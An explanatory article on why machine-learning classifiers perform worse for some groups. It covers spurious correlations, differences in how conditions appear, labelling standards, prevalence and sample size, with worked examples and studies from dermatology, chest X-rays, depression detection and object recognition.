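# Why classifiers do worse for some groups: how the label appears, how it is annotated, and how many examples there are

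## What does it mean for a classifier to do worse for one group, and what can cause it?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might sort chest X-rays into those with and without signs of disease, or online comments into toxic and acceptable. A case's category is its label. Developers usually build a classifier from examples that already have labels (the training data) instead of writing the sorting rule themselves. They run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels, then check the model on new examples (the test data).

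A model can do well on the test data as a whole and badly for one group, or subgroup, such as women, people with dark skin, speakers of a dialect, the patients of one hospital or the images from one make of scanner. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of AI evaluations, calls this "disparate performance" and attributes it to sparse data, skewed datasets and modelling decisions. That list is reasonable, but "skewed" covers several different faults, and fixing one may not fix another. The best known is a spurious correlation, where the model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the label in the training data. Three others get less attention. The same condition can look different in different groups, annotators can hold different groups to different standards, and a group can have too few examples.

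### How a gap shows up in the numbers

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or "ordinary training" from here on. It picks the model f with the lowest average error on the n training examples:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is the input of example i, y_i is its label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from that label. The formula has no term for groups. A group with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight in the average, so a model can do badly on that group without raising the average loss much.

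Most classifiers produce a score and predict "positive" when the score reaches some threshold. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it flags. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

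These measures matter because accuracy depends on how common the condition is. If 5% of a group is ill, a model that calls everybody healthy is 95% accurate for that group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) includes experiments that search automatically for the subgroups a model serves badly. For a model that detects an enlarged heart, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the subgroups. The share of positive cases also ranged from 0.08 to 0.61, which could explain part of the spread in accuracy. It could not explain the spread in sensitivity, from 0.10 (missing nine in ten positive cases) to 0.98, or in AUC, from 0.67 to 0.89.

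### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that gives a simple example of a spurious correlation. They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds and trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background alone predicts the label well. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the model classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It classified every training image correctly, including those 56, so its training accuracy did not reveal the gap.

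The same thing happened with people. A set of 162,770 celebrity photographs, used for the task of recognising blond hair, included 1,387 of blond men. Accuracy was 41.1% for the worst combination of hair colour and gender. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on spurious features as still quite common across machine-learning benchmarks.

A spurious correlation can also cause a gap between groups that are not defined by the spurious feature. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that diagnosed one sex better than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. The model was treating chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and men and women had them in different proportions. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally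 well for both sexes.

### A notation for the causes

Comparing this cause with the others requires some notation. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses Z for the true condition, such as whether a patient has a disease. Nobody observes Z directly. The recorded label Y is somebody's report of Z, and it can be wrong. A is the group. The input X, here an image, has two parts: X_Z, the features that the condition produces, and X_A, the features that come with the group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z is the lesion and X_A may be the pigmentation of the surrounding skin.

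With arrows for "causes", the simplest situation looks like this:

Z → X_Z, Z → Y, A → X_A

Nothing connects the group to the condition, to its appearance or to its label. Jones and colleagues call such data unbiased, and their formal test is that Y is independent of X_A given X_Z:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Once a model has information about the lesion, skin tone doesn't improve its prediction of the label. Adding an arrow from A to any of the other three variables makes the test fail, because it creates a path from X_A through A to Y.

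An arrow from A to X_Z means that P(X_Z | Z, a) differs between groups, so the same true condition produces different visible features in different groups. This is a manifestation difference, which Jones and colleagues call a presentation disparity. Their example is a group whose members are diagnosed late in a disease, so the same condition looks more severe on their X-rays.

An arrow from A to Y means that P(Y | Z, a) differs between groups, so cases with the same true condition receive different labels depending on their group. This happens, for example, when hospitals follow different diagnostic practices. Such an annotation difference is label bias when it makes one group's labels systematically wrong.

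The third possibility is a prevalence difference, represented by an arrow from A to Z. P(Z | a) then differs, so the condition is more common in one group than in another.

Bayes' rule puts all three on one line. For a patient in group a with condition features x_Z, the probability of a positive label is

P(Y=1 | x_Z, a) = [Σ_z P(Y=1 | z, a) P(x_Z | z, a) P(z | a)] / [Σ_z P(x_Z | z, a) P(z | a)]

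The formula has a factor each for annotation, manifestation and prevalence. If none of them varies with a, the result doesn't either, and inferring the group does not help a model.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, 20% of patients are ill, and the labels are correct. Of every 100 patients, 16 are ill with a shadow and 8 are healthy with one, so a patient with a shadow has a positive label with probability 16/24, or 67%. Now change one thing at a time in a second group:

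- The disease casts a shadow in only 40% of ill patients. The figure falls to 8/16, or 50%.
- Annotators record a quarter of the ill patients as healthy. The figure is 12/24, again 50%.
- The disease is twice as common, at 40%. The figure rises to 32/38, or 84%.

In each case, a model can lower its average error by using X_A to identify the patient's group, and ordinary training encourages this. Because both figures are 50%, data from patients with a shadow can't in practice distinguish a fainter disease from careless annotators.

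Differences in appearance and differences in prevalence affect a classifier differently. The rule "shadow means ill" has a true positive rate of 80% in the first group, but 40% in a group where the disease is fainter. In a group where the disease is instead twice as common, the rule keeps its true positive rate of 80% and its false positive rate of 10%, and only its accuracy changes, from 88% to 86%. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, if only prevalence differs, any model that doesn't use the group has equal true and false positive rates across groups. Equal rates are no longer guaranteed if the condition presents differently across groups, or if the model uses the group, even when only prevalence differs. An image model can use the group without being told it, as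 long as X_A is in the image.

### Too few examples

Under-representation is a different kind of cause because it changes only the number of examples. If we delete nine tenths of one group's patients at random, the condition looks the same as before, annotators follow the same standard, and the disease is just as common in that group. The data still pass the test for being unbiased.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits a classifier's error on a group into bias, variance and noise. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that comes from choosing a type of model too inflexible to fit the group. Variance is error that comes from the particular sample of training data, since another sample would have produced a different model. Noise is the error that remains. Variance is higher for a group with few examples, because the model's behaviour for that group depends more on which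 examples happen to be in the sample. More examples of the same kind therefore help an under-represented group, but they would not help a group with biased labels, because the new labels would be biased in the same way.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sort the causes along different lines, and their scheme is useful because it gives under-representation a formula of its own. They split the input into core features, which belong to the label, and attributes a, such as a background or a demographic group, and write

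P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

A spurious correlation inflates the middle term because, in training, the attribute is much more common with one label than it is overall. Under-representation, which they call attribute imbalance, also affects the middle term, but in this case one attribute is much rarer than another under the same label. Class imbalance, where one label is rare, affects P(y). In a fourth type, some attributes never occur in training.

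The scheme treats the first term as fixed, so it doesn't cover a condition that looks different from group to group, or labels that follow different standards. Jones and colleagues include both but leave out the number of examples. Real datasets also mix the types. Yang and colleagues count three of their four types in the bird data, which is the textbook case of a spurious correlation but also under-represents some combinations. The largest combination has 3,498 images (73%) and the smallest has 56 (1.2%).

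### What "spurious" means here

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers a spurious correlation was one that fails to generalise to new data, in 104 one that is irrelevant to the task, in 80 one that does harm, and in 53 one that a human would not use. (A paper could fall under several headings.) A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still generalise to new data. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so the link between them is not causal, but it is stable and would work well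 for prediction.

Another source of confusion is whether these problems count as spurious correlations. Alloula and colleagues, who study which groups to use when correcting for a spurious correlation, list differences in manifestation, differences in annotation and under-representation as other types of bias. Jones and colleagues say that manifestation and annotation differences cause group features to become "spuriously correlated" with the label. These statements are compatible because Alloula and colleagues classify problems by their source, while Jones and colleagues describe the result in the model, a group feature that predicts the label in training and should not.

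The bird example also fits this notation, with A as the background. Waterbirds are more common in the "water" group than in the "land" group. This difference in prevalence disappears when the background doesn't depend on the kind of bird.

From here on, "spurious correlation" means a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. We name it as a cause only when the link comes from which cases happened to enter the training data, while the condition looks the same everywhere and the labels follow one standard. When the root cause is a manifestation or annotation difference, we name that difference instead and call the group features "misleadingly predictive".

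### Fair and unfair differences

Data can fail the test for being unbiased even when nothing is wrong with them. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with pairs of medical examples in which the same arrow in the diagram is harmless in one case and harmful in the other.

Differences in prevalence between groups can reflect the disease itself or how the data were collected. Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age, and a model that reads brain scans should use that fact. In a set of skin-lesion images, a disease may look more or less common in one racial group only because its members have less access to dermatology clinics and the dataset includes only people who reached one.

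Breast cancer shows up differently in men and women because of a biological difference in breast tissue density. Policy alone can also make the disease look different in two regions, if patients in one are referred for ultrasound at a later stage than patients in the other.

Doctors may properly consider a patient's age when they choose between labeling a case as osteoporosis or a similar disease. By contrast, if a language model labels a dataset from radiology reports and is more accurate in English than in Spanish, patients in Spanish-speaking places get worse labels. An image classifier can learn this link between place and label quality from the traces that local scanners leave in the images.

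As a rule of thumb, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the difference would still be there. If it would, the difference is fair and the model should learn it. If not, the difference is unfair and the model should ignore it. This turns a question about fairness into one about a shift between two datasets. The fairest model is the one that does best on an unbiased test set, which lacks the unfair difference and may be only hypothetical.

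We have to ask not only whether the difference would persist but also whether it *should*, and we can't answer that from any dataset. The late referrals may well continue at the hospitals that buy the model, but that wouldn't make them fair. Jones and colleagues therefore also ask in their checklist whether a known biological mechanism underlies the difference, and whether a medical ethicist would think it appropriate to use the group information.

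### Whether the model can see the group, and what no model can fix

A group difference affects a model differently depending on whether the input gives the group away. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call the ease of telling a case's group from the input alone subgroup separability. It enters through the law of total probability:

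p(y|x) = Σ_a p(y|x, a) p(a|x)

The prediction for an input x is an average of the predictions suited to each group, weighted by p(a|x), the probability that the case belongs to group a. If the group can be reliably inferred from x, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If x contains no information about the group, the model uses the same weights for every case.

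In the earlier example, annotators record a quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy. A model that can tell the two groups apart gives patients with a shadow a 50% probability of illness in the mislabelled group and 67% in the other. If the groups are the same size, a model that cannot tell them apart gives all patients with a shadow 58%. The labels are equally wrong in both cases, but in the second case the error affects both groups and creates no gap between them. How easily a model can tell groups apart varies widely between kinds of medical image, so both outcomes are realistic.

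Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible model makes with the inputs it is given. It exists because the inputs normally do not completely determine the outcome, which also depends on hidden factors (*Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, 2021). *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) adds that this error comes from the data, not the learning process, and that experiments often cannot estimate it directly because nobody has the best possible model to compare with.

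Noise, the error that even the best rule makes, can differ between groups. In the invented example, the best rule for the first group gets 12 patients in 100 wrong: 4 who are ill without a shadow and 8 who are healthy with one. Where only 40% of ill patients have a shadow, the best rule gets 20 in 100 wrong. Better training can't close that gap. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* proves that, in general, when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their errors only with additional information, such as a second kind of scan, or by doing worse than it could. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off, without helping the other, is called levelling down. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness even when the data represent the population well, because the best model for every group will usually not perform equally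 in all of them.

| Cause | What it changes | In the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Which features accompany the label in training but not in use | For a feature a, P(Z given a) differs between training and use |
| Manifestation difference | How the same condition looks in different groups | P(X_Z given Z and a) |
| Annotation difference | Which label the same condition receives in different groups | P(Y given Z and a) |
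| Prevalence difference | How common the condition is in different groups | P(Z given a) |
| Under-representation | How many training examples a group has | The number of examples with A = a; the distributions above can stay the same |

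## What happens when the same label looks different from group to group?

Inflammation looks red on light skin, but it often looks purple, brown or grey on the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which researchers commonly use to record skin tone. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer diagnosis of skin conditions, adds that redness is harder to see on darker skin, so doctors miss eczema and other inflammatory diseases there or score them as milder.

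This example combines two kinds of manifestation difference: the sign appears in a different colour, and it may also stand out less from the surrounding skin. If the signal takes a different form but is just as strong, a model with the right rule for the group can be as accurate for that group as for any other, but no rule can make up for a weaker signal.

### Three groups and one cut-off

A simple example is a classifier that reduces each case to one number, such as the darkness of a shadow on a scan, and predicts "positive" when the number is above a cut-off. In every group, half the cases are positive, and the numbers within each class follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The groups therefore differ only in where the curves are centred.

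In group 1, negatives centre on 0 and positives on 2. The best cut-off is 1, halfway between them, which puts Φ(1) = 84% of each class on the correct side. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre.

In group 2 the condition is fainter, and positives centre on 1. The cut-off of 1 still gets 84% of negatives right, but half the positives now fall below it, so accuracy is 67%. The best cut-off for this group, 0.5, raises accuracy only to Φ(0.5) = 69%.

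In group 3 both curves move up by 1, so negatives centre on 1 and positives on 3. The shared cut-off correctly classifies 98% of positives but only half the negatives, for an accuracy of 74%. A cut-off of 2 restores accuracy to 84%.

| Group | Negatives centre on | Positives centre on | Accuracy, shared cut-off of 1 | Accuracy, group's own best cut-off | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
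| 1 | 0 | 2 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 2 (weaker signal) | 0 | 1 | 67% | 69% | 0.76 |
| 3 (signal elsewhere) | 1 | 3 | 74% | 84% | 0.92 |

If the centres are d standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d/2). In group 2, d is 1, so no classifier using this measurement alone can have an error rate below 31%. More training cases from group 2 would only locate the cut-off of 0.5 more precisely. Averaging four independent, equally precise readings of each case would halve the standard deviation, which would double d to 2 and raise the best possible accuracy to 84%. Group 3 needs only a separate cut-off.

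The AUC within a group, which is Φ(d/√2) here, doesn't depend on the cut-off. If a group's accuracy is low but its AUC is as high as other groups', the cut-off is probably in the wrong place for that group. A low AUC is harder to interpret. An image has thousands of features, and the signal may have moved to one that the model doesn't use, such as purple when the model uses red. The AUC then falls even though the image contains all the information a better model would need.

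Accuracy also depends on how many examples come from each group. Suppose a developer trains one model on groups 1 and 3, and the model can't tell which group a case belongs to. If the groups are the same size, the best single cut-off is 1.5, and accuracy is 81% in both. If group 3 supplies only a tenth of the data, the best cut-off is about 1.08, and accuracy is 84% in group 1 and 75% in group 3. Adding cases from group 3 would raise accuracy for that group and slightly lower it for group 1. A model that can identify the group avoids this trade-off because it can use a separate cut-off for each.

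### One label, several conditions

Cases can also be harder to classify in one group because its members tend to have a different form of the condition. Melanoma, a skin cancer, has several forms. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) explains that the most common form often has the classic signs, such as an irregular border and uneven colour. Nodular melanoma often lacks them. Acral lentiginous melanoma grows on the palms, on the soles or around the nails, and makes up a larger share of melanoma cases in people with darker skin.

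Hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several subtypes, a model performs better on some than on others, and the dataset doesn't record which subtype each case is. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a common subtype and 50% of cases of a rare one, regardless of the patient's group. It will detect 88% of all cases in a group where 5% of cases are the rare subtype, but only 74% in a group where 40% are.

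In the notation of the previous section, with s for the subtype,

P(x_Z | Z=1, a) = Σ_s P(x_Z | s) P(s | Z=1, a)

The first factor inside the sum is the same for every group, but the second differs. At the level of the recorded label, this is a manifestation difference because "melanoma" looks different on average in the two groups, while at the level of subtypes it is a difference in prevalence. The distinction matters when developers collect more data, because the model lacks examples of the rare subtype, and some of those can come from patients in the other group. Adding more patients from the badly served group who have the common subtype would help little.

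### Depression in Facebook posts

People with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more than others do, and researchers have built models that estimate depression from such habits. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) examined whether these habits are the same in Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 English speakers, half Black and half White. The two groups were similar in age and in the balance of men and women. Participants shared their Facebook posts and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on the severity of depression.

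White participants with more severe depression used "I" words more, but among Black participants, use of these words was unrelated to severity. Use varied about as much among Black participants as among White participants, so a lack of variation does not explain the difference. Use of five clusters of negative words, on themes such as worthlessness, self-criticism and being an outsider, was also associated with depression only among White participants.

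The researchers then trained one model on each group, using similar amounts of text, and tested both models on people from each group whose text was not used in training. The figures are correlations between predicted and reported severity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
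| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

A correlation of 0.392 accounts for about 15% of the variation in severity, and one of 0.126 for less than 2%. Training only on data from Black participants didn't improve predictions for Black participants.

The results look most like group 2 in the example, with a weaker signal in the features that the researchers measured. If the signal had merely moved to other words, the model trained on Black participants should have learned the new pattern and done best on Black participants, but it did better on White ones. A difference in numbers can't explain the results either, because the groups were the same size, and the same amount of data was enough to learn a useful pattern from White participants. Still, a faint pattern takes more data to learn than a strong one, and each model had only a few hundred people to learn from, so a larger study might get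 well above 0.126.

A signal of depression that is weak in Facebook posts may be strong elsewhere. Rai and colleagues consider two explanations: depression may not show in the language of Black individuals, or it may show in markers they didn't examine, such as tone of voice and speed of speech. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects to the first explanation. Facebook is public, and people who face prejudice have more reason to keep signs of mental illness to private conversations. He also points out that BERT, a language model the study used, was trained only on books and Wikipedia. He suggests that newer models might interpret text by Black authors better, perhaps partly because they were trained on more of it. Finally, Black Americans differ a great deal among themselves.

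The point about public posts is persuasive, and researchers could test it with private messages or therapy transcripts. The point about BERT explains less, because the gap appears both in the BERT version (0.347 for White participants and 0.058 for Black participants, each with a model trained on their own group) and in the table, whose correlations come from models based on word counts and topics. Neither side raises the possibility that the two groups answered the PHQ-9 questions differently. The PHQ-9 score is only a report of the true condition, so if they did, the labels would be less comparable than they seem, and that would be an annotation difference.

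### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in people's homes, with each household's country and monthly income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used it to test six object-recognition systems, including ones from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM. The photographs covered 117 kinds of item in 264 homes across 54 countries. Each system gave its five best guesses, and annotators judged whether any of them matched the label.

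Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. In one example, all six systems classified the soap in a Nepalese home as food.

DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to objects that look different and to unfamiliar settings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom, but they based this on looking through examples. They also found that three widely used image collections contained few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to the populations of those places. The objects that look unfamiliar are the same ones that the training data lack, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

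Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) later partly separated them in *Culture Affordance Atlas* by keeping the images and the model fixed and changing only the words. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. For each of 270 labels, they retrieved as many top-scoring images as there were images with that label, and calculated the share that were correct. They then replaced the label with a description of what the object is for, so that "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 points with a newer model, SigLIP2.

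A shortage of training images can't explain the part of the gap that disappeared, because the model had seen the same images before and after. It could already connect a straw mat with sleeping, but not with the word "bed". However, overall performance fell, so the gap may have narrowed partly because results for richer homes got worse. A prompt that combined the label and the function worked better, clearly improving results for poorer homes with small losses for richer ones.

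The study also shows that one label can cover very different objects. In 38% of cases on average, the object in the photograph didn't match its label. For instance, a photograph of charcoal from a home in Malawi is labelled "toothpaste". These labels describe what an object is used for, while the model has learned what objects are called, so the problem is partly one of labelling policy. Examples of some objects are also scarce. ImageNet, a standard training dataset, has a category for only 8 of the 100 rarest objects in the collection, and 34 have no category in any of the seven datasets the researchers checked.

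General progress in computer vision doesn't seem to remove the gap. *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar data. On a Dollar Street test of 1,600 images, the models with better predicted performance were more accurate for all income groups, but they gained more percentage points on images from higher-income homes.

### Skin disease on darker skin

Dermatology has the most evidence, but the findings are mixed. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, finds that AUC is on average 0.07 higher for lighter skin and attributes the gap to unbalanced training data.

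To study the gap, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions, all diagnosed by biopsy. They sought to match patients with dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) to patients with light skin (types I and II) who had the same diagnosis, the same sex and a similar age. This matching largely rules out hidden stratification as an explanation for a gap in performance between the two groups.

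They tested how well three existing models tell malignant lesions from benign ones, then fine-tuned two of them (continued their training) on DDI images. The table gives the AUC.

| Model | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | not available | not available |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
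| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Before fine-tuning, DeepDerm was no better than chance on dark skin. It detected 69% of malignant lesions on light skin and 23% on dark skin. After fine-tuning, both models did at least as well on dark skin as on light. If malignancy were much harder to see on dark skin, a gap should have remained, so a weaker signal probably doesn't explain the original gap. This conclusion applies to lesions that a doctor found suspicious enough to biopsy, and the fine-tuned models' AUCs, in the 0.70s, are still modest.

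Fine-tuning can't show whether the models had lacked examples in general or examples of a different appearance, because DeepDerm and HAM 10000 had learned mostly from white patients and new images of dark skin supply both. Special training methods could not replace those images. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to even out performance across groups, and the AUC on dark skin was between 0.45 and 0.50. This was not an entirely fair test of the methods, since the training data didn't record skin tone and the researchers had to use each image's source instead.

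Human experts also did worse on dark skin. Three dermatologists, judging the photographs by majority vote, caught 72% of malignant lesions on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues mention colour balance in photography and the shortage of dark skin in teaching materials as possible reasons. If the teaching materials are a cause, the dermatologists had the same problem as a classifier trained on too few examples.

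Training on equal numbers of images from each group tests the role of sample size more directly. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on 150 images of lighter skin and another on 150 images of darker skin to tell melanoma from another skin cancer. The model for lighter skin did better, and Aggarwal suggests that disease may vary more in appearance on darker skin. But both models performed close to chance, and each test set had only 15 melanomas, so the difference in sensitivity (0.60 against 0.53) comes from a single image.

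*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (Shah, Sankhe and colleagues, 2025) reports a better version of this experiment, with the opposite result. Every model was trained on 165 images, half malignant and half benign, and each experiment was repeated 20 times. When the images came equally from three skin-tone groups, the AUC was 0.83 for the lightest group, 0.86 for the middle one and 0.93 for the darkest.

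They also trained a separate model for each group, and these models scored 0.87, 0.89 and 0.93 on their own groups. A model trained only on the darkest group scored 0.79 on the lightest, compared with 0.87 for the lightest group's own model, so the useful features seem to differ somewhat between groups. The separate models' advantage over the mixed model is harder to interpret. It may come partly from having three times as many relevant examples, since each separate model trained on 165 images from its own group and the mixed model trained on about 55 from each. The darkest group also had only 216 images in total, from two collections, and its malignant lesions may have been unusually easy to classify.

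Other recent studies suggest that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, took a model trained on skin cancers and fitted a simple classifier to its internal features. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 0.62 on familiar cancer images. It was 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections, where guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 for four models. The worst group was not always the darkest, and for the cancer model it was the lightest.

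This fits with an earlier study of 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025). According to Kunwor and colleagues, it found that errors varied more with the type of condition than with the patient's demographic group.

The drop from 0.62 to 0.21 needs caution because it is between two different tasks with different categories. Each skin-tone figure is the best group's score minus the worst group's, so it can never be negative, and with 55 to 77 test images per group, chance alone would produce some gap. The study is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar diseases are a serious problem, but weak evidence for or against an effect of skin tone.

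Results for general-purpose chatbots are also mixed. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, includes a 2025 study of 324 biopsy-confirmed images in which ChatGPT-4o was less sensitive to melanoma on darker skin. Frederickson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 460 lesions divided equally among five skin-tone classes and found no systematic decline on darker skin.

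However, GPT-5.2 told malignant from benign lesions with only 56% accuracy on images taken with a skin microscope. That is little better than guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall in any group. Its sensitivity also differed between groups despite the similar averages. It flagged about 80% of malignant lesions in the two darkest classes and between 38% and 48% in the three lightest. This could mean that it uses a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant on darker skin.

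### What helps, and how far

When a condition appears through different features in some groups, the remedy is to collect training examples of every form it takes, including each subtype. The fine-tuning on DDI is the clearest success. A small number of examples can be enough. In experiments by Kunwor and colleagues, a model already trained on a broad range of skin images reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41 with ten labelled images per category. The model trained on cancers reached only 0.19 with the same images, because its internal features hardly distinguished the new conditions from each other. New examples help only if the model can represent what makes them different, so a model with narrow training may need retraining from an earlier stage.

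When the signal is weaker, the remedy is a better or additional measurement. For depression this could be speech or private conversation, and for skin it could be better photography or a second kind of image. Frederickson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 an ordinary close-up photograph of each lesion along with the microscope image, and performance improved modestly in all skin-tone classes.

Improving accuracy for every group doesn't necessarily close the gap between them. If both groups in the bell-curve example get four readings instead of one, accuracy rises from 84% to 98% in group 1 and from 69% to 84% in group 2, but the gap only shrinks from 15 points to 14. To close it, developers would have to find a measurement that is especially informative for group 2, or give the extra readings to that group alone.

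Some differences in appearance come from the health system rather than the body. Hospitals can remove the cause of these differences by referring patients from every group at the same stage of disease and scanning them with the same equipment and settings. This changes only new images, so the existing training data still contain the old difference. Whether learning that difference helps or harms a model's accuracy depends on whether the difference will last.

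### Differences that last and differences that should not

Breast cancer looks different in men and women, which Jones and colleagues use as an example of a fair difference. Ordinary training is suitable here because the same difference will exist in any hospital that uses the model, so the relationship between image and disease will match the training data. If the best rule differs between men and women, the model should learn both rules, and developers may even want to include the patient's sex as an input. The disease may still be easier to see in one sex, so a gap in performance wouldn't by itself mean that the model is biased.

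In the ultrasound example, one region refers patients early and another refers them late, and these policies can change. Suppose the bell curve for healthy patients centres on 0 in both regions, while the curve for ill patients centres on 1 in the early region and 2 in the late region, where their disease is more advanced. The scanners in each region leave traces in the images, so the model can tell the regions apart. With ordinary training, it learns a cut-off of 0.5 for the early region and 1 for the late one.

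On test data from the same hospitals, the model appears to serve the late region better, with an accuracy of 84% against 69% in the other region. If the late region then starts to refer its patients early, its ill patients will centre on 1. But the model has learned the old referral policy along with the disease, so it will still recognise the region's scanners and apply the cut-off of 1. It will miss half of the ill patients there, compared with 31% in the other region.

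Jones and colleagues know of no general way to correct this from the existing data. Giving the late region more weight doesn't help, because its images show advanced disease however heavily they are weighted. Hiding the region from the model doesn't recover the right rule either. If the regions are the same size, a model that can't tell them apart would use a cut-off of about 0.8. If both regions referred patients early, it would miss 42% of ill patients in each, which would close the gap but leave the early region worse off than before.

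A further problem with real images is that the stage of the disease itself reveals the region, so a method that removes all traces of the region may also remove signs of the disease. Jones and colleagues suspect that a similar problem explains a puzzling result on CIFAR-S, a benchmark in which researchers turned some photographs grey to create two groups. Training a model to ignore the difference between grey and colour made it worse at recognising the objects. They conjecture that removing the colour also changed what the objects look like.

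The data don't include examples of how the disease looks at an early stage on the late region's scanners, and the simplest way to get them is to scan patients there earlier. Jones and colleagues also suggest generating synthetic images of how a scan would have looked under a different policy. This requires correct assumptions about how the disease progresses, and checking those assumptions would again require scans from early-stage patients.

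## What happens when groups are labelled by different standards?

An annotation difference changes only the labels recorded for the scans, whereas late referral in the ultrasound example changed the scans themselves. Ordinary training treats every label as true.

### Missed diagnoses and misread reports

Most labels in medical datasets begin as a doctor's opinion. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, more of that group's ill patients are labelled healthy. One example is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which restricts airflow through the lungs. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, cite a 2018 study which found that doctors miss COPD more often in Black patients than in non-Hispanic white ones. The disparity appeared at all severities of measured airflow obstruction,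 so milder disease in Black patients doesn't explain it.

In large collections of chest X-rays, labels can also go wrong when a program extracts them from the reports radiologists have already written on each image. One such program, the CheXpert labeller, uses hand-written rules to detect 14 common findings. Developers accept automated labels because collections that experts have labelled by hand are so small. These often contain fewer than 1,000 images, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

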